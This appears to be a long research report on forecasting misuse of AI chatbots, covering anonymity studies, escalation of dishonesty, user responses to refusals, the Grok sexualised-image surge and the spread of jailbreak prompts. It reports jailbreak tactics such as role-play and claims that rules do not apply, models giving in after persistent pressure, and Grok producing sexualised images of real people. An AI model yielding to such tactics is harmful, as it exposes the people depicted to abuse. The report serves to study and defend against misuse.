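People tend to reveal more about themselves online when they are anonymous. Across 14 studies, the average correlation between anonymity and self-disclosure was 0.184, so anonymity accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how much people disclosed. Results differed widely between studies, and neither the type of anonymity, the way researchers measured disclosure nor the task explained the differences. The correlation is evidence that anonymity can make people less inhibited, but telling a chatbot about a divorce doesn't break a rule, so the correlation can't be used to estimate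 how many probing attempts users will make.

Anonymity online usually comes with other conditions, such as not seeing the other person. Lapidot-Lefler and Barak (2012), in *Effects of anonymity, invisibility, and lack of eye-contact on toxic online disinhibition*, varied these conditions separately. Pairs of strangers in different rooms chatted by computer. Some exchanged personal details, some could see each other from the side by webcam, and some had close-up cameras that allowed eye contact. Lack of eye contact contributed most to hostility. According to Scientific American, people were twice as likely to be hostile when they couldn't see each other's eyes, and pairs who kept eye contact rarely made threats even when they were otherwise anonymous. Hostility was also high among people who used their real names but had no eye contact.

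A forecaster should treat the 2012 result as the finding of a single experiment. *The benign online disinhibition effect*, a follow-up by the same researchers, used a similar design with 144 people, but it measured self-disclosure and helpfulness instead of hostility, and eye contact was not the decisive factor. Even if the 2012 result is correct, it is not much use for forecasting misuse of text chatbots. None of them offers eye contact, so the lack of it can't explain why one service has more misuse than another, or why misuse grows between week 1 and week 20.

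Krysowski and Tremewan (2021) asked in *Why Does Anonymity Make Us Misbehave* whether anonymous people think bad behaviour is more acceptable or just care less about what is acceptable. They used a dictator game, in which one person divides €10 and the other has to take what is offered. Dividers who knew that the recipient would see their photograph and first name gave away €3.88 on average, while anonymous dividers gave €2.18.

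Another 147 people rated how socially appropriate each possible split was, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 4 (very appropriate). They earned €10 if a randomly chosen rating matched the most common answer in their session, which gave them a reason to report what they thought others would say. They didn't find selfish splits more acceptable when the divider was anonymous and, if anything, judged them slightly more harshly.

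Krysowski and Tremewan then combined the choices and the ratings in a simple model:

value of a choice = α × money kept + β × appropriateness

The ratio of β to α is the amount of money a person would give up for one extra point of appropriateness. The best rating is three points above the worst, so going from worst to best is worth 3β/α. Anonymity did not change people's idea of fairness, but it reduced the amount they would give up for this improvement by a quarter, from €6.82 for people whose recipient would see them to €5.11 for anonymous people.

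This result fits a loss of restraint better than a change of norms, though it doesn't show that anyone lost self-awareness. It also depended on the recipient. In another version, the researchers photographed the dividers but showed no one the pictures, and they gave about as little as the anonymous dividers had. A chatbot user who asks for a burglary plan has no recipient to face, even if the company knows the user's name.

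### Real names outside the laboratory

In 2007, South Korea began requiring large websites to verify the identity of people who posted on them. Users could still post under nicknames, so they were anonymous to each other but not to the website or the police. If anonymity were a major cause of bad behaviour, the rule should have produced a visible improvement. The Constitutional Court struck it down in 2012, partly because it saw no clear fall in illegal and malicious posts. Without a similar group of websites exempt from the rule, it is hard to tell what would have happened otherwise. Still, the rule resembles an AI company's request for a phone number, and it is a reason not to assume that verification will greatly reduce misuse.

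People may even behave worse under their own names if their audience approves. In *Digital Social Norm Enforcement* (2016), Rost, Stahel and Frey studied more than 500,000 comments on a German petition website and found that named commenters were more aggressive than anonymous ones. They argued that people who think they are defending a public standard have no reason to hide. Krysowski and Tremewan mention a milder example, a dictator game in which first-year economics students gave more when they collected their payment in private than when they did so in front of several hundred classmates. The students may not have been embarrassed to look selfish in front of other economics students.

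These named users had an audience to impress. If requests are public, someone who enjoys a reputation for outrageous prompts might probe a model more under a recognisable name than anonymously. In a private chat, that motive applies only if the user plans to post a screenshot.

### A finding that failed its replication

A company might also hope to make users feel less anonymous without collecting any information about them. In *Knowledge about others reduces one's own sense of anonymity* (*Nature*, 2022), Shah and LaForest reported that people who learn about a stranger start to feel that the stranger knows more about them. They ran nine laboratory experiments and a field experiment in New York City, where they mailed residents everyday information about their local police officers. Residents came to think that the officers knew more about illegal activity, and crime may have fallen. Shah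 said in an account by the business school Chicago Booth that the effect had faded quickly and that the mailings weren't a ready-made way to prevent crime.

Metskas (2022), in *Report #3*, repeated Study 2A, one of the laboratory experiments, and did not reproduce its main result. This weakens the case for applying the idea to a chatbot, where a company could cheaply give its bot a name and a life story, or introduce the staff who review flagged conversations, and then lower its forecast of probing attempts.

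In Study 2A, people wrote four true statements and one lie about themselves. They believed a partner would read all five and guess which was the lie, though no partner existed. Half read four true statements about this partner, and the other half read nothing. Everyone then estimated the chance that the partner would spot their lie.

| | Original (462 people) | Replication (475 people) |
|---|---|---|
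| Expected chance of detection, with information | 41.1% | 33.2% |
| Expected chance of detection, without information | 33.3% | 33.0% |
| Feeling of knowing the partner (1–7), with information | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Feeling of knowing the partner (1–7), without information | 1.9 | 1.6 |

In both versions, people who had read about the partner felt they knew the partner better. In the original version only, they also thought the partner was more likely to catch them lying.

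The original result may have come from a difference between the groups in how many people believed the partner was real. In Shah and LaForest's sample, 58% of those who read about a partner believed this, against 41% of those who read nothing. In the replication the figures were closer, at 59% and 54%. Shah and LaForest noticed the imbalance and repeated their analysis using only the believers, but Metskas points out that the people who believed in a partner they knew nothing about may have differed from the other believers in ways that affected their answers.

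Metskas did not repeat the other eight laboratory experiments or the New York study, so the failure to replicate applies only to Study 2A. But that is the study a company would need, because it tests whether people expect to be caught. Forecasters should not lower their estimates of misuse for a chatbot with a life story until a test on real users finds a reduction.

Experts and enthusiasts can't reliably predict such failures, either. Before the result came out, 53 people on the forecasting site Metaculus (2022) collectively gave the study a 71% chance of replicating.

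### What to enter in the forecast

Much of this evidence doesn't transfer to a private chat. The user sees no other users to copy or impress, so the findings on conformity don't apply directly. Experiments on hostility are a poor guide because there is no person on the other end for an insult to hurt. There is also usually no recipient who sees the user's face and feels cheated. Some requests do have a victim outside the conversation, such as a request for a sexualised picture of a classmate. People's estimate of whether the company could trace and punish them plausibly still matters in a private chat.

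We can reasonably assume that anonymity towards the company has a small effect that varies with the setting and may be zero. To put this in numbers, we can assume that users' inclinations to probe follow a bell curve and that the 5% with the strongest inclination actually do it. Anonymity then shifts everyone's inclination by some fraction of a standard deviation.

| Shift caused by anonymity (standard deviations) | Share of users who probe |
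|---|---|
| −0.1 | 4.0% |
| 0 | 5.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.1% |
| 0.35 | 9.8% |

The top and bottom rows give a sensible range, with 0.1 as a central guess. The upper limit of 0.35 comes from converting the average correlations for conformity (0.16) and self-disclosure (0.184) to standard deviations, which gives about that figure. It is probably too high for misuse, which neither correlation covers. The lower limit is negative because people sometimes behave worse when named than when anonymous. Both limits are judgements, and slightly different ones would be defensible. A shift that psychologists would call small can nearly double the number of users who probe, because probing is rare and many users are just short of trying it.

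For a service with 10,000 users, the range is about 400 to 980 probers, compared with 500 if everyone had to identify themselves. A forecaster should make this adjustment once, when using data on identified users to predict the behaviour of anonymous ones, and not again each week. A company that starts from WildChat data and requires a phone number would make the adjustment in reverse. If users are as anonymous in week 20 as in week 1, anonymity alone gives no reason to expect growth.

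The range also leaves out any change in who uses the service. Most of the experiments assigned people to be anonymous or identified, but users of a real service choose. Dropping the log-in could attract people who want forbidden material, as WildChat may have done, along with many harmless users who dislike filling in forms. A company that can offer access both with and without a log-in should count the two groups of users separately and replace the range with its own figures as soon as it has them.

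## Whether individual users go further with each attempt

If a user's anonymity stays constant, it gives them no reason to ask for worse things in week 20 than in week 1. Many people would still expect requests to get worse through a slippery slope, in which someone breaks a small rule, feels a bit less bad about it each time, and moves on to bigger ones. If chatbot users follow this pattern, a pupil who gets a homework helper to say a rude word in September could be asking it for help with blackmail by December. A forecast would then need to include growing severity even if no new users signed up.

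### Lying about a jar of pennies

The best-known evidence for a slippery slope is an experiment that Neil Garrett and colleagues published in 2016. Participants saw photographs of jars of pennies and advised a partner how much money each jar held. The partner, who was secretly working with the researchers, supposedly saw a smaller picture for less time and then submitted an estimate for both of them. Participants thought their partner expected accurate estimates to earn them both more, but the researchers had privately told participants the real payment rules, which changed after every 60 jars.

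Under one rule, accuracy really did pay both people, so participants had no reason to lie. The researchers used this advice as a benchmark. If someone said £20 for a jar under this rule and £28 for the same jar when overestimates paid better, they counted £8 of dishonesty. They could therefore measure lying without telling anyone to lie or asking anyone to confess. The results for 55 people were:

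| Who gained from an overestimate | Average dishonesty | Correlation between dishonesty and number of jars seen |
|---|---|---|
| Participant, at the partner's expense | £7.11 | 0.66 |
| Both | £12.84 | 0.83 |
| Partner, at the participant's expense | −£0.16 | −0.23 (not significant) |

Lies grew only when the participant gained from them. In a second experiment with 25 other people, lies grew when only the participant gained but not when only the partner did. Boredom or tiredness should have affected both cases equally.

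The correlations are high partly because the researchers averaged all 55 people's answers for each position in the sequence, which smooths out individual differences. As in the Copilot study, the average could also hide a few people who escalated steeply while the rest stayed the same.

Of the 55 people, 25 did the task in a brain scanner. As they repeated self-serving lies, brain areas associated with emotion, mainly the amygdala, responded less to each pound of dishonesty. A larger drop in response on one jar tended to come before a larger increase in lying on the next. The researchers suggested that people get used to the bad feeling that normally limits their lying. This is plausible, but 25 people is a small sample for such a subtle link, and amygdala activity is not a direct measure of guilt.

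### Later experiments on repeated cheating

Researchers have since found rising dishonesty in some tasks but not in others. One possible reason is that they paid participants differently. Garrett and colleagues promised to pay for one randomly chosen jar. In a 2015 experiment by Effron and colleagues, participants received their total earnings from 20 rounds and lied more at their last chance than when many rounds remained.

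Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*, tested both payment schemes on 76 students, who rolled a virtual die 20 times and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Lying became more common over time when students were paid for one random round, but rose and then fell when they were paid for all rounds. The rise and fall is unreliable because the researchers fitted a curve that was forced to start from zero lying before the first round. That type of curve would then rise and fall even if students had lied at a steady rate. The difference between the two groups is better supported, since it also appeared in an analysis that didn't assume any particular curve.

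However, Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022), in *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, found no significant rise in lying under either scheme. In their first experiment, 40 people reported 90 die rolls each, believing that every roll would add to their bonus. The average report fell from 3.82 in the first half to 3.70 in the second. Honest reports would average 3.5. In the second experiment, 46 people tried both payment schemes, and lying didn't grow significantly even when only one random roll counted. The participants also had to memorise strings of letters, which reduced their lying and may have hidden a trend.

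Neither team repeated the penny-jar task or scanned anyone's brain. Their experiments therefore test the general idea that dishonesty escalates, and the amygdala result still depends on data from the original 25 people.

In other tasks, the rise has ranged from steep to barely visible. In *Beyond monetary value*, the cheating rate rose from 27% in the first block of trials to 63% in the last when people cheated for points, and from 11% to 45% when they cheated for money. In *Lie to my face*, where people lied to each other in person, the trend was so slight that 100 trials would raise a 50% chance of lying to about 55%. *Unraveling the neural basis of repeated moral decisions* reports that participants tended to match their earlier choices, which would produce steady behaviour instead of escalation.

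The published results may also overstate escalation. In *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, Bartoš examined 286 test results from 99 articles and estimated that few would replicate and that many studies were missing from the published record. This is a reason to give less weight to single experiments in this field, including those that found no escalation.

Some people skip the small transgressions altogether. In the bribery game described in Scientific American's *Leaping into Corruption*, some players could offer a public official a large bribe straight away, while others could do so only after offering a small one. Across four experiments, *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* found more large bribes in the first group, contrary to the slippery slope theory. A company that watches for a gradual build-up could miss a user whose first message asks for something terrible.

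Even if the penny-jar result is correct, it covers at most about an hour of continuous lying for money. Participants made 60 similar decisions in a row, received no feedback and were expected to stay until the end. Chatbot users can leave whenever they like, may go days between attempts, and find out immediately whether each one worked. Many are also curious about one particular thing and may lose interest once they get it. If a forecaster applied the growth per jar to each attempt over 20 weeks, most of the result would have no support from the experiment.

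### Good behaviour as an excuse

Another theory is that a user might probe because they behaved well earlier. *Moral licensing* means behaving worse after doing something good, as if the good deed had earned permission. For example, a pupil who has done an hour of honest maths with the homework helper might feel entitled to ask for an obscene limerick.

A 2015 meta-analysis by Blanken and colleagues found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, and another in 2017 found about the same. In 2019, Kuper and Bott corrected for journals' preference for positive results. One method gave an effect of 0.18 and another gave −0.05, which is effectively zero.

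A 2025 meta-analysis of 115 experiments, with 21,770 participants, compared experiments in which other people could see what participants did with experiments in which they couldn't. Before any such correction, the effect was 0.65 when participants were watched and 0.13 when they weren't. After correction, these became 0.51 and −0.01. If this is right, people relax after impressing an audience and don't need to excuse themselves in private. The experiments may have differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't prove that being watched caused the difference.

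For a private chat, a forecaster should set the licensing effect to zero. Under the bell-curve method from the discussion of anonymity, the 2015 figure would raise the share of users who probe after good behaviour from 5% to about 9%, and an adjustment that large would need much better evidence.

### What users do after a refusal

The penny-jar participants received no reply to their lies, but a chatbot user always gets one, and that reply could encourage or discourage further attempts. Compliance may reward the user and lead to a bolder request. A refusal may end the matter or provoke the user into rephrasing and retrying.

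Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M logs from 2023 to mid-2025 to estimate how refusals affect whether a user sends another message in the same conversation. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt one day and answer it the next. This let Kireyev compare what users did after near-identical prompts received different replies. The analysis included only prompts that moderation software had given at least a slight risk score.

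Thirteen combinations of model and user group had enough data. In seven, a refusal cut the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Comparing similar prompts changed some of these estimates considerably. For the model Koala-13b, refused users were 21 points less likely to continue, but the estimated effect of the refusal was only 3 points once similar prompts were compared. People who make risky requests often leave early whatever the reply.

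An AI judge then classified the next message in conversations that continued. Excluding blank messages, 58% of users repeated or rephrased the request after a refusal, and another 20% tried jailbreak tactics such as role-play, manipulation or threats. Only 6.5% used such tactics after the model complied.

Only 2% to 3% of refusals led straight to a jailbreak attempt, because most users stopped after being refused. The 13 combinations contain about 22,000 refusals. Only 3,046 of those conversations continued, and about a fifth of these went straight to a jailbreak attempt. In the largest group, users of a version of GPT-4 Turbo, roughly 40% of conversations continued when the model hadn't refused. If 6.5% of those included jailbreak tactics, the share of non-refusals followed by a jailbreak attempt is also 2% to 3%. The comparison is rough because it mixes figures from different groups and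 because refused users had often asked for riskier things already. Still, refusals may change what the remaining users do without increasing the total number of jailbreak attempts.

A user who stops replying may not have given up. Some open a new conversation and paste in the same prompt, which Kireyev's measure counts as leaving. The model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another, so users who keep trying have some chance of success. One GPT-4 Turbo user sent a prompt twice in the same month and got one refusal and one answer. Another prompt, for an episode of a series based on the film *Encanto* in which one character hypnotises another to act like a dog, appears word for word in ten conversations. The model refused nine times and complied once.

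Persistent users can also distort the average. In a group using GPT-3.5 Turbo, refusals appeared to make people 8 points more likely to continue, though the uncertainty range ran from a 6-point fall to a 22-point rise. Blank messages, which prompt the model to try again, made up 41% of the replies to refusals in this group. When Kireyev compared only different users, the estimate fell to about 2 points, and the true effect could easily be zero.

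Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, found that when a simulated user persisted, the models they tested became more likely to comply with requests they had first refused. Such reversals may be getting less common. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) compared sixty models and found that newer ones hold their position under pressure from a user more often than older ones.

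A rise in refusals can also make users seem more determined. One fixed version of GPT-4 Turbo refused 8.4% of the risky prompts in November 2023 and 25.4% in March 2024, probably because people were sending it different prompts. If a steady 2% to 3% of refusals lead to a jailbreak attempt, tripling the refusals will triple these attempts, even if users are no more determined than before.

For a permissive model, the important question is whether compliance leads to more severe requests. Kireyev's figures can't settle this because they cover only whether people continued and whether they used jailbreak tactics. If a story-writing bot supplies a mildly violent scene and the user then plainly asks for a much worse one, the user has escalated in severity without a jailbreak. A forecast can include a term linking compliance to further attempts, but the size of that term is still a guess. The data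 also share the biases of WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, cover only English conversations and come from models that are now well out of date.

### When casual probers leave

When probers leave, average severity can rise even if no individual user escalates, just as attempts per prober can. Suppose a company rates each attempt from 1 (silly) to 10 (catastrophic). Casual probers always make requests rated 2, and determined probers always make ones rated 7. Everyone makes one attempt a week until they leave, and nobody new arrives. Each week, 20% of the casual probers and 2% of the determined ones leave.

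| | Week 1 | Week 5 | Week 10 | Week 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual probers | 900 | 369 | 121 | 13 |
| Determined probers | 100 | 92 | 83 | 68 |
| Total attempts | 1,000 | 461 | 204 | 81 |
| Average severity | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.2 |

Average severity has more than doubled, though no individual user has changed and the number of severe attempts has fallen by a third. The average rose because the people who remain differ from those who left, an effect called *survivorship*. A chart of average severity by attempt number would be just as misleading, because almost everyone who makes a twentieth attempt is a determined prober. A company that responded by warning every user after a first mild attempt would mostly be warning people who were about to lose interest.

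People also choose which services to use. *Selection effects on dishonest behavior* (2021) concluded that people of low moral character are likely to eventually dominate settings that make cheating easy. A permissive model known for complying could similarly gain determined probers while losing casual ones, and average severity would then rise even faster than in the table.

### Following the same accounts

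A company has to compare each user's later attempts with their earlier ones to tell survivorship from escalation. In the example, the 81 accounts still active in week 20 have an average severity of 6.2 that week, and the same accounts also averaged 6.2 in week 1. If they had escalated, their week 1 average would have been lower. This comparison needs only an account identifier, a date and a severity rating for each attempt, including those the model refused.

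The company should choose which accounts to study by when they joined or first probed the model, not by how severe their latest request was. Accounts chosen for an unusually severe latest request will usually have milder earlier ones, simply because the company picked them at their worst. Reviewers should rate each request's severity without seeing its date or the model's reply, since either could influence their rating.

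The spread of individual changes matters as well as the average. If 5% of accounts climb by 4 points and the rest stay the same, the average rises by only 0.2, though those few accounts could be making a large share of all attempts. The records should also include ordinary activity and suspensions, because users stop probing for different reasons. Someone who stops probing but still uses the homework helper every day has lost interest in probing, whereas someone whose account was suspended might have continued.

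The company could test whether compliance leads users to make worse requests by adapting Kireyev's comparison of near-identical prompts. It would follow each account for several weeks, across conversations, and rate the severity of the user's later requests. A permissive model may refuse too rarely for this to work. Kireyev had to exclude one group using GPT-4.1 mini from the main results because it contained only 178 refusals among 9,844 risky conversations.

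Until a company has such data, its central forecast should assume that the severity of each user's attempts stays constant over time. A more pessimistic forecast could assume that it rises for a small minority of users.

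## How misuse spread through a user population: the Grok image surge

Misuse can grow quickly because more people join in, even if no individual user's attempts get worse. The best-documented example comes from the winter of 2025–26, when users of X asked Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexualised pictures. The requests and results were public, so several groups could count them during the surge.

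### From a new feature to millions of images

xAI, the company that owns X and makes Grok, released image editing in December 2025. A user could reply to somebody's photo, mention Grok's account and describe a change, and Grok would post the edited picture in the same thread. Requests to undress people increased throughout December, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from a European non-profit. On 31 December Elon Musk, who runs xAI, shared joke pictures made with Grok, including one of himself in a bikini.

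*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), compared the nine days before Musk's posts with the nine days that began with them. Grok posted 311,762 images in the first period and more than 4.4 million in the second, about 14 times as many.

On 8 or 9 January (sources differ), X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Neither restriction covered Grok's separate app and website.

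The 4.4 million include harmless pictures. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 images at random and put the share of sexualised images at about 65%. Its broader definition also covered men and children, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear. Sampling error for 20,000 images would rarely exceed one percentage point, so the gap between the two estimates must come mostly from the definitions and the software.

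The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh made a third count, reported in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, she found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, or 160,000 in the day. The New York Times estimate works out at a similar figure, about 200,000 a day. But Oh also calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, according to The Star's reprint of the Bloomberg article. If that share applies to the same day, she saw about 190,000 images in all, well under half the daily average in the New York Times data, so she may have captured only some of the images.

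None of these counts compares the number of people making requests before and after 31 December. The fourteenfold rise could have come from more people asking, the same people asking more often, or both. But it clearly did not come from just a handful of accounts. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January, and they came from 8,500 different users.

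It is also unclear how many of the requests were probing attempts in the strict sense. X said it already had zero tolerance for non-consensual nudity, but it did not announce its ban on putting real people in bikinis until 14 January. A strict count might have jumped that day simply because the rules changed.

### Why 65% and 3% do not form a trend

Fontana and colleagues' five-week sample began on 19 February, after the restrictions. Grok made an image in about 50,000 of the 2 million conversations, and about 3% of those 50,000 were confirmed cases of abuse. This figure alone does not establish that abuse fell from 65% to 3%.

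| Period | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 25 December–1 January | Images with someone in minimal clothing | 53% |
| 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| 13–14 January | Images with someone in minimal clothing | Below 10% |
| 19 February–27 March | Image conversations with a confirmed request for a sexualised picture of a real person | 3% |

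The 65% is based on what the pictures showed, regardless of who was in them or what the user had typed, so it could include an invented character in a swimsuit or a user's own holiday photo. The 3% includes only cases with an explicit request about a real person. When Fontana and colleagues excluded the 57 conversations in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture, the 3% figure fell slightly, to 2.94%.

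Both percentages also depend on the compliance rate, because they leave out refusals. If users request 1,000 images, 650 of them sexualised, and Grok fulfils every request, the sexualised share is 65%. If X then adds a filter that blocks 630 of those 650 requests, Grok makes 370 images, 20 of them sexualised, and the share drops to about 5% even though the number of attempts hasn't changed.

The users had changed as well, because by February only subscribers could make images through Grok's public account. Fontana and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether abuse rose or fell after the restrictions, because they have no comparable earlier sample. Over the five weeks they studied, the daily share was mostly in the low single digits and peaked slightly above 6%, so the abuse continued at a low level instead of coming in one burst.

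AI Forensics' two figures, 53% and below 10%, are the best comparison available because they use the same measure. They are good evidence that Grok's public output changed within two weeks, but not that users' requests changed.

### What drove the surge

The feature was already free and easy to use before Musk's posts, so this alone can't explain why the number of images jumped that week, but it probably made the jump possible. If the feature had refused such requests, Musk's posts could hardly have led to millions of images.

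The feature was easy to use. AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough, so users didn't have to trick the model. Fontana and colleagues point out that making and spreading such a picture used to require finding a suitable tool, obtaining a photo, generating the image in private and then posting it somewhere, whereas on X it took a single reply. On the day Oh counted 6,700 images an hour on X, the other five leading websites for such pictures averaged 79. But X also had far more visitors than a specialist website, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ease of use.

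Publicity is the explanation that best fits the timing, but Musk's posts came when requests were already rising and the feature was only weeks old, so some growth would probably have happened without them. More people also learned what Grok could do from news coverage of the scandal. X was busier than usual too. Its head of product said on 6 January that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, though he didn't mention the images. More visitors would mean more requests of every kind, but X's traffic can't have risen anywhere near fourteenfold.

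Imitation probably added to the effect of publicity. Grok's reply appeared under the user's request, so anyone reading the thread could see which wording had worked. In Bouchaud's sample of posts mentioning Grok, 95% were replies, nearly all to someone else's post. The Quint reported that users also traded successful prompts on Reddit and Discord. When Grok began refusing some of these prompts, people discussed how to reword them.

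Different mixes of publicity and imitation can produce the same total number of images. Suppose that Musk's posts led directly to 1,000 requests, and that the pictures from every 10 requests inspired 9 more. The total would be 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10,000 requests. The total would be the same if the posts led directly to 10,000 requests and nobody imitated anybody. This matters to a company because hiding the pictures from other users would prevent nine-tenths of the requests in the first case and none in the second. The diffusion equation used to build a forecast has a separate term for each effect, but estimates of the two terms from a single surge are very uncertain.

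People made these requests in public, from accounts that X could identify and suspend, so the surge did not depend on private anonymity. Many may still have felt hard to recognise. Bouchaud found a face in only 30% of the profile pictures of people who asked Grok for images, and a first name in 27% of their usernames. The surge fits the explanation that people follow the norms they see around them, but it also fits the simpler one that users with nicknames didn't expect any consequences.

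A free and compliant feature, a famous promoter and a public feed of examples all appeared within a month. To separate their effects, someone would have had to change one at a time, for example by hiding other people's edited pictures from a random group of users, as in the test with the story gallery.

The surge is also well documented because it was so large. Researchers rarely write reports about image features that launch without trouble, so a forecaster can't use this case to estimate how likely a surge is. A company planning a free, public image feature could reasonably prepare for a fourteenfold rise within nine days as a worst case, but that figure would be a poor estimate of what usually happens.

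### Why the images declined

Grok's output fell after the restrictions. Bouchaud's software classed at least a quarter of the posts mentioning Grok in late December as requests for images. In Fontana and colleagues' sample from February and March, Grok made an image in only 2.5% of conversations. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is for requests and the second is for images made, but such a large gap suggests that people were using the public account for images much less.

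Some of the decline must have come from people losing access. According to AI Forensics, verified users, who are mostly paying subscribers, accounted for 22% of the images before the paywall and nearly all of them afterwards. If those users had carried on as before and nobody else had subscribed, the number of images would have fallen by 78% without any deterrence, meaning without anyone who could still make a request deciding not to.

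The paywall may have deterred some people too. Payment details make users easier to trace, and DW reported that xAI had introduced the limit to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* argues that the paywall turned abuse into something people could buy, but also that it offered a way to track offenders. Ashley St. Clair, a target of the images, doubted that it would help and told Fortune (2026) that many of the accounts targeting her already belonged to verified users.

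A paywall reduces the number of images, but it reduces the sexualised share only if subscribers ask for different things from other users. By 13–14 January the share had dropped below 10%, about when X announced its block. AI Forensics took this as a sign that X had put some safeguards in place. Subscribers may also have become more cautious as regulators opened investigations, or they may have lost interest. X could tell these explanations apart by checking whether subscribers kept asking for sexualised images and were refused, which would point to the safeguards, or stopped asking, which would point to caution or boredom.

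On 3 January, Musk warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Oh's count of 6,700 images an hour came two days later. The warning didn't end the surge, though there might have been more images without it.

Some users who could no longer use Grok's public account may have moved to its app or website, where sexualised images were still easy to get and outside researchers can't count requests. Nine Reuters reporters tested the private chatbot with clothed photos of themselves and each other, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. It produced sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. With so few prompts, the drop from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time.

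An earlier case offers some evidence of such a shift. In April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. MrDeepfakes, a large website for such material, closed a week later. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tracked three other forums for 48 weeks. They used activity in other pornographic categories on each forum to estimate how many fakes people would have posted or requested if neither event had happened. Posts or requests rose above that estimate on all three forums.

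The design can't separate the effect of the law from that of the closure. On one forum the rise began before either event. Image generators were also improving throughout, which would increase the number of fakes but not of ordinary pornography. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign that the forums were removing images, so their result is weak evidence about the effects of an enforced law. Still, the rise is more consistent with people moving to other sites than with people giving up.

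In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found sexualised deepfakes still available on the Grok platform, though some could be old images that nobody had deleted. Vergnolle (2026) notes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that a European Union ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in early December. The ban is too recent to have produced any evidence of its effect.

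### How text jailbreaks spread

Text jailbreaks seem to spread more slowly. In *Do Anything Now* (2024), Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted on sites such as Reddit and Discord between December 2022 and December 2023. They sorted these into 131 clusters of similar prompts, which they call "communities". According to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), the same strategies kept recurring, including role-play, invented settings and claims that the usual rules didn't apply.

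*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected 198 attack methods from public English-language forums between January and May 2025, or about 40 a month. Discord supplied 43% of them, Reddit 31%, the code-sharing site GitHub 18% and other forums the rest. The earlier collection found more than 100 a month, but the two teams searched different places and applied different filters, and *PrompTrend*'s software discarded most of what it found, so the lower rate doesn't mean that jailbreaking had declined.

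Neither collection can be compared directly with the Grok figures, because the collections count posted prompts, while each Grok image is a single use of a prompt. One posted prompt might have had one user or a million. WildChat records individual uses, but it had only a tiny fraction of X's users.

There are better reasons to expect misuse of private chatbots to grow more slowly. Someone who wants a text jailbreak has to know that such prompts exist, find one that still works and paste it into a private chat, where nobody else sees the result. On X, people saw working requests in their feeds. Users of a private chatbot therefore have fewer chances to imitate each other, unless they post screenshots or the company adds a public gallery.

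The places where people trade prompts can also change abruptly. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that Reddit banned its ChatGPT jailbreaking forum in December 2025. X changed its terms to forbid jailbreaking from 15 January 2026. A company that watches such forums for early signs of a surge may see activity drop after a ban because users have moved somewhere it doesn't monitor.

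## Building a forecast of probing attempts

To prepare for week 20, a company needs an estimate of that week's attempts and a range around it. It can produce both with a spreadsheet and a handful of inputs. The company can measure some inputs in its own logs and borrow some from other services, but it will have to guess the rest. The forecaster should keep a label of "measured", "borrowed" or "guessed" beside each input, because the guesses are hard to identify once the inputs have been multiplied together.

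### Users, probers and attempts

The forecast starts with the three factors that make up the total:

attempts = active users × share who probe × attempts per prober

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users a week, and 1% of them make 3 probing attempts each. That gives 30,000 attempts a week.

A company with a running service can measure all three factors, after correcting for its detector's mistakes. Before a launch, it has to take the last two from other sources, and it should check how those sources defined them. For example, the 5% that Creo and colleagues found is a share of conversations with toxic wording, so it can't be used as the share of users who break a rule. A share taken from another source may also need the small correction for anonymity, which could be zero.

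Now suppose that the number of users grows by 20% and the share who probe doubles. Attempts rise to 1,200,000 × 2% × 3 = 72,000, or 2.4 times as many. Changing one factor at a time doesn't fully explain this rise. The extra users alone would add 6,000 attempts and the higher share alone would add 30,000, but the total rose by 42,000. The other 6,000 come from the two changes combined, since the extra users also probe at the higher rate. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so they leave nothing over:

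ln 2.4 = ln 1.2 + ln 2

0.875 = 0.182 + 0.693

On this scale, the extra users account for 21% of the growth (0.182 ÷ 0.875), and the higher share of users who probe accounts for 79%. The company should find out why a larger share of users is probing before it looks into the growth in sign-ups.

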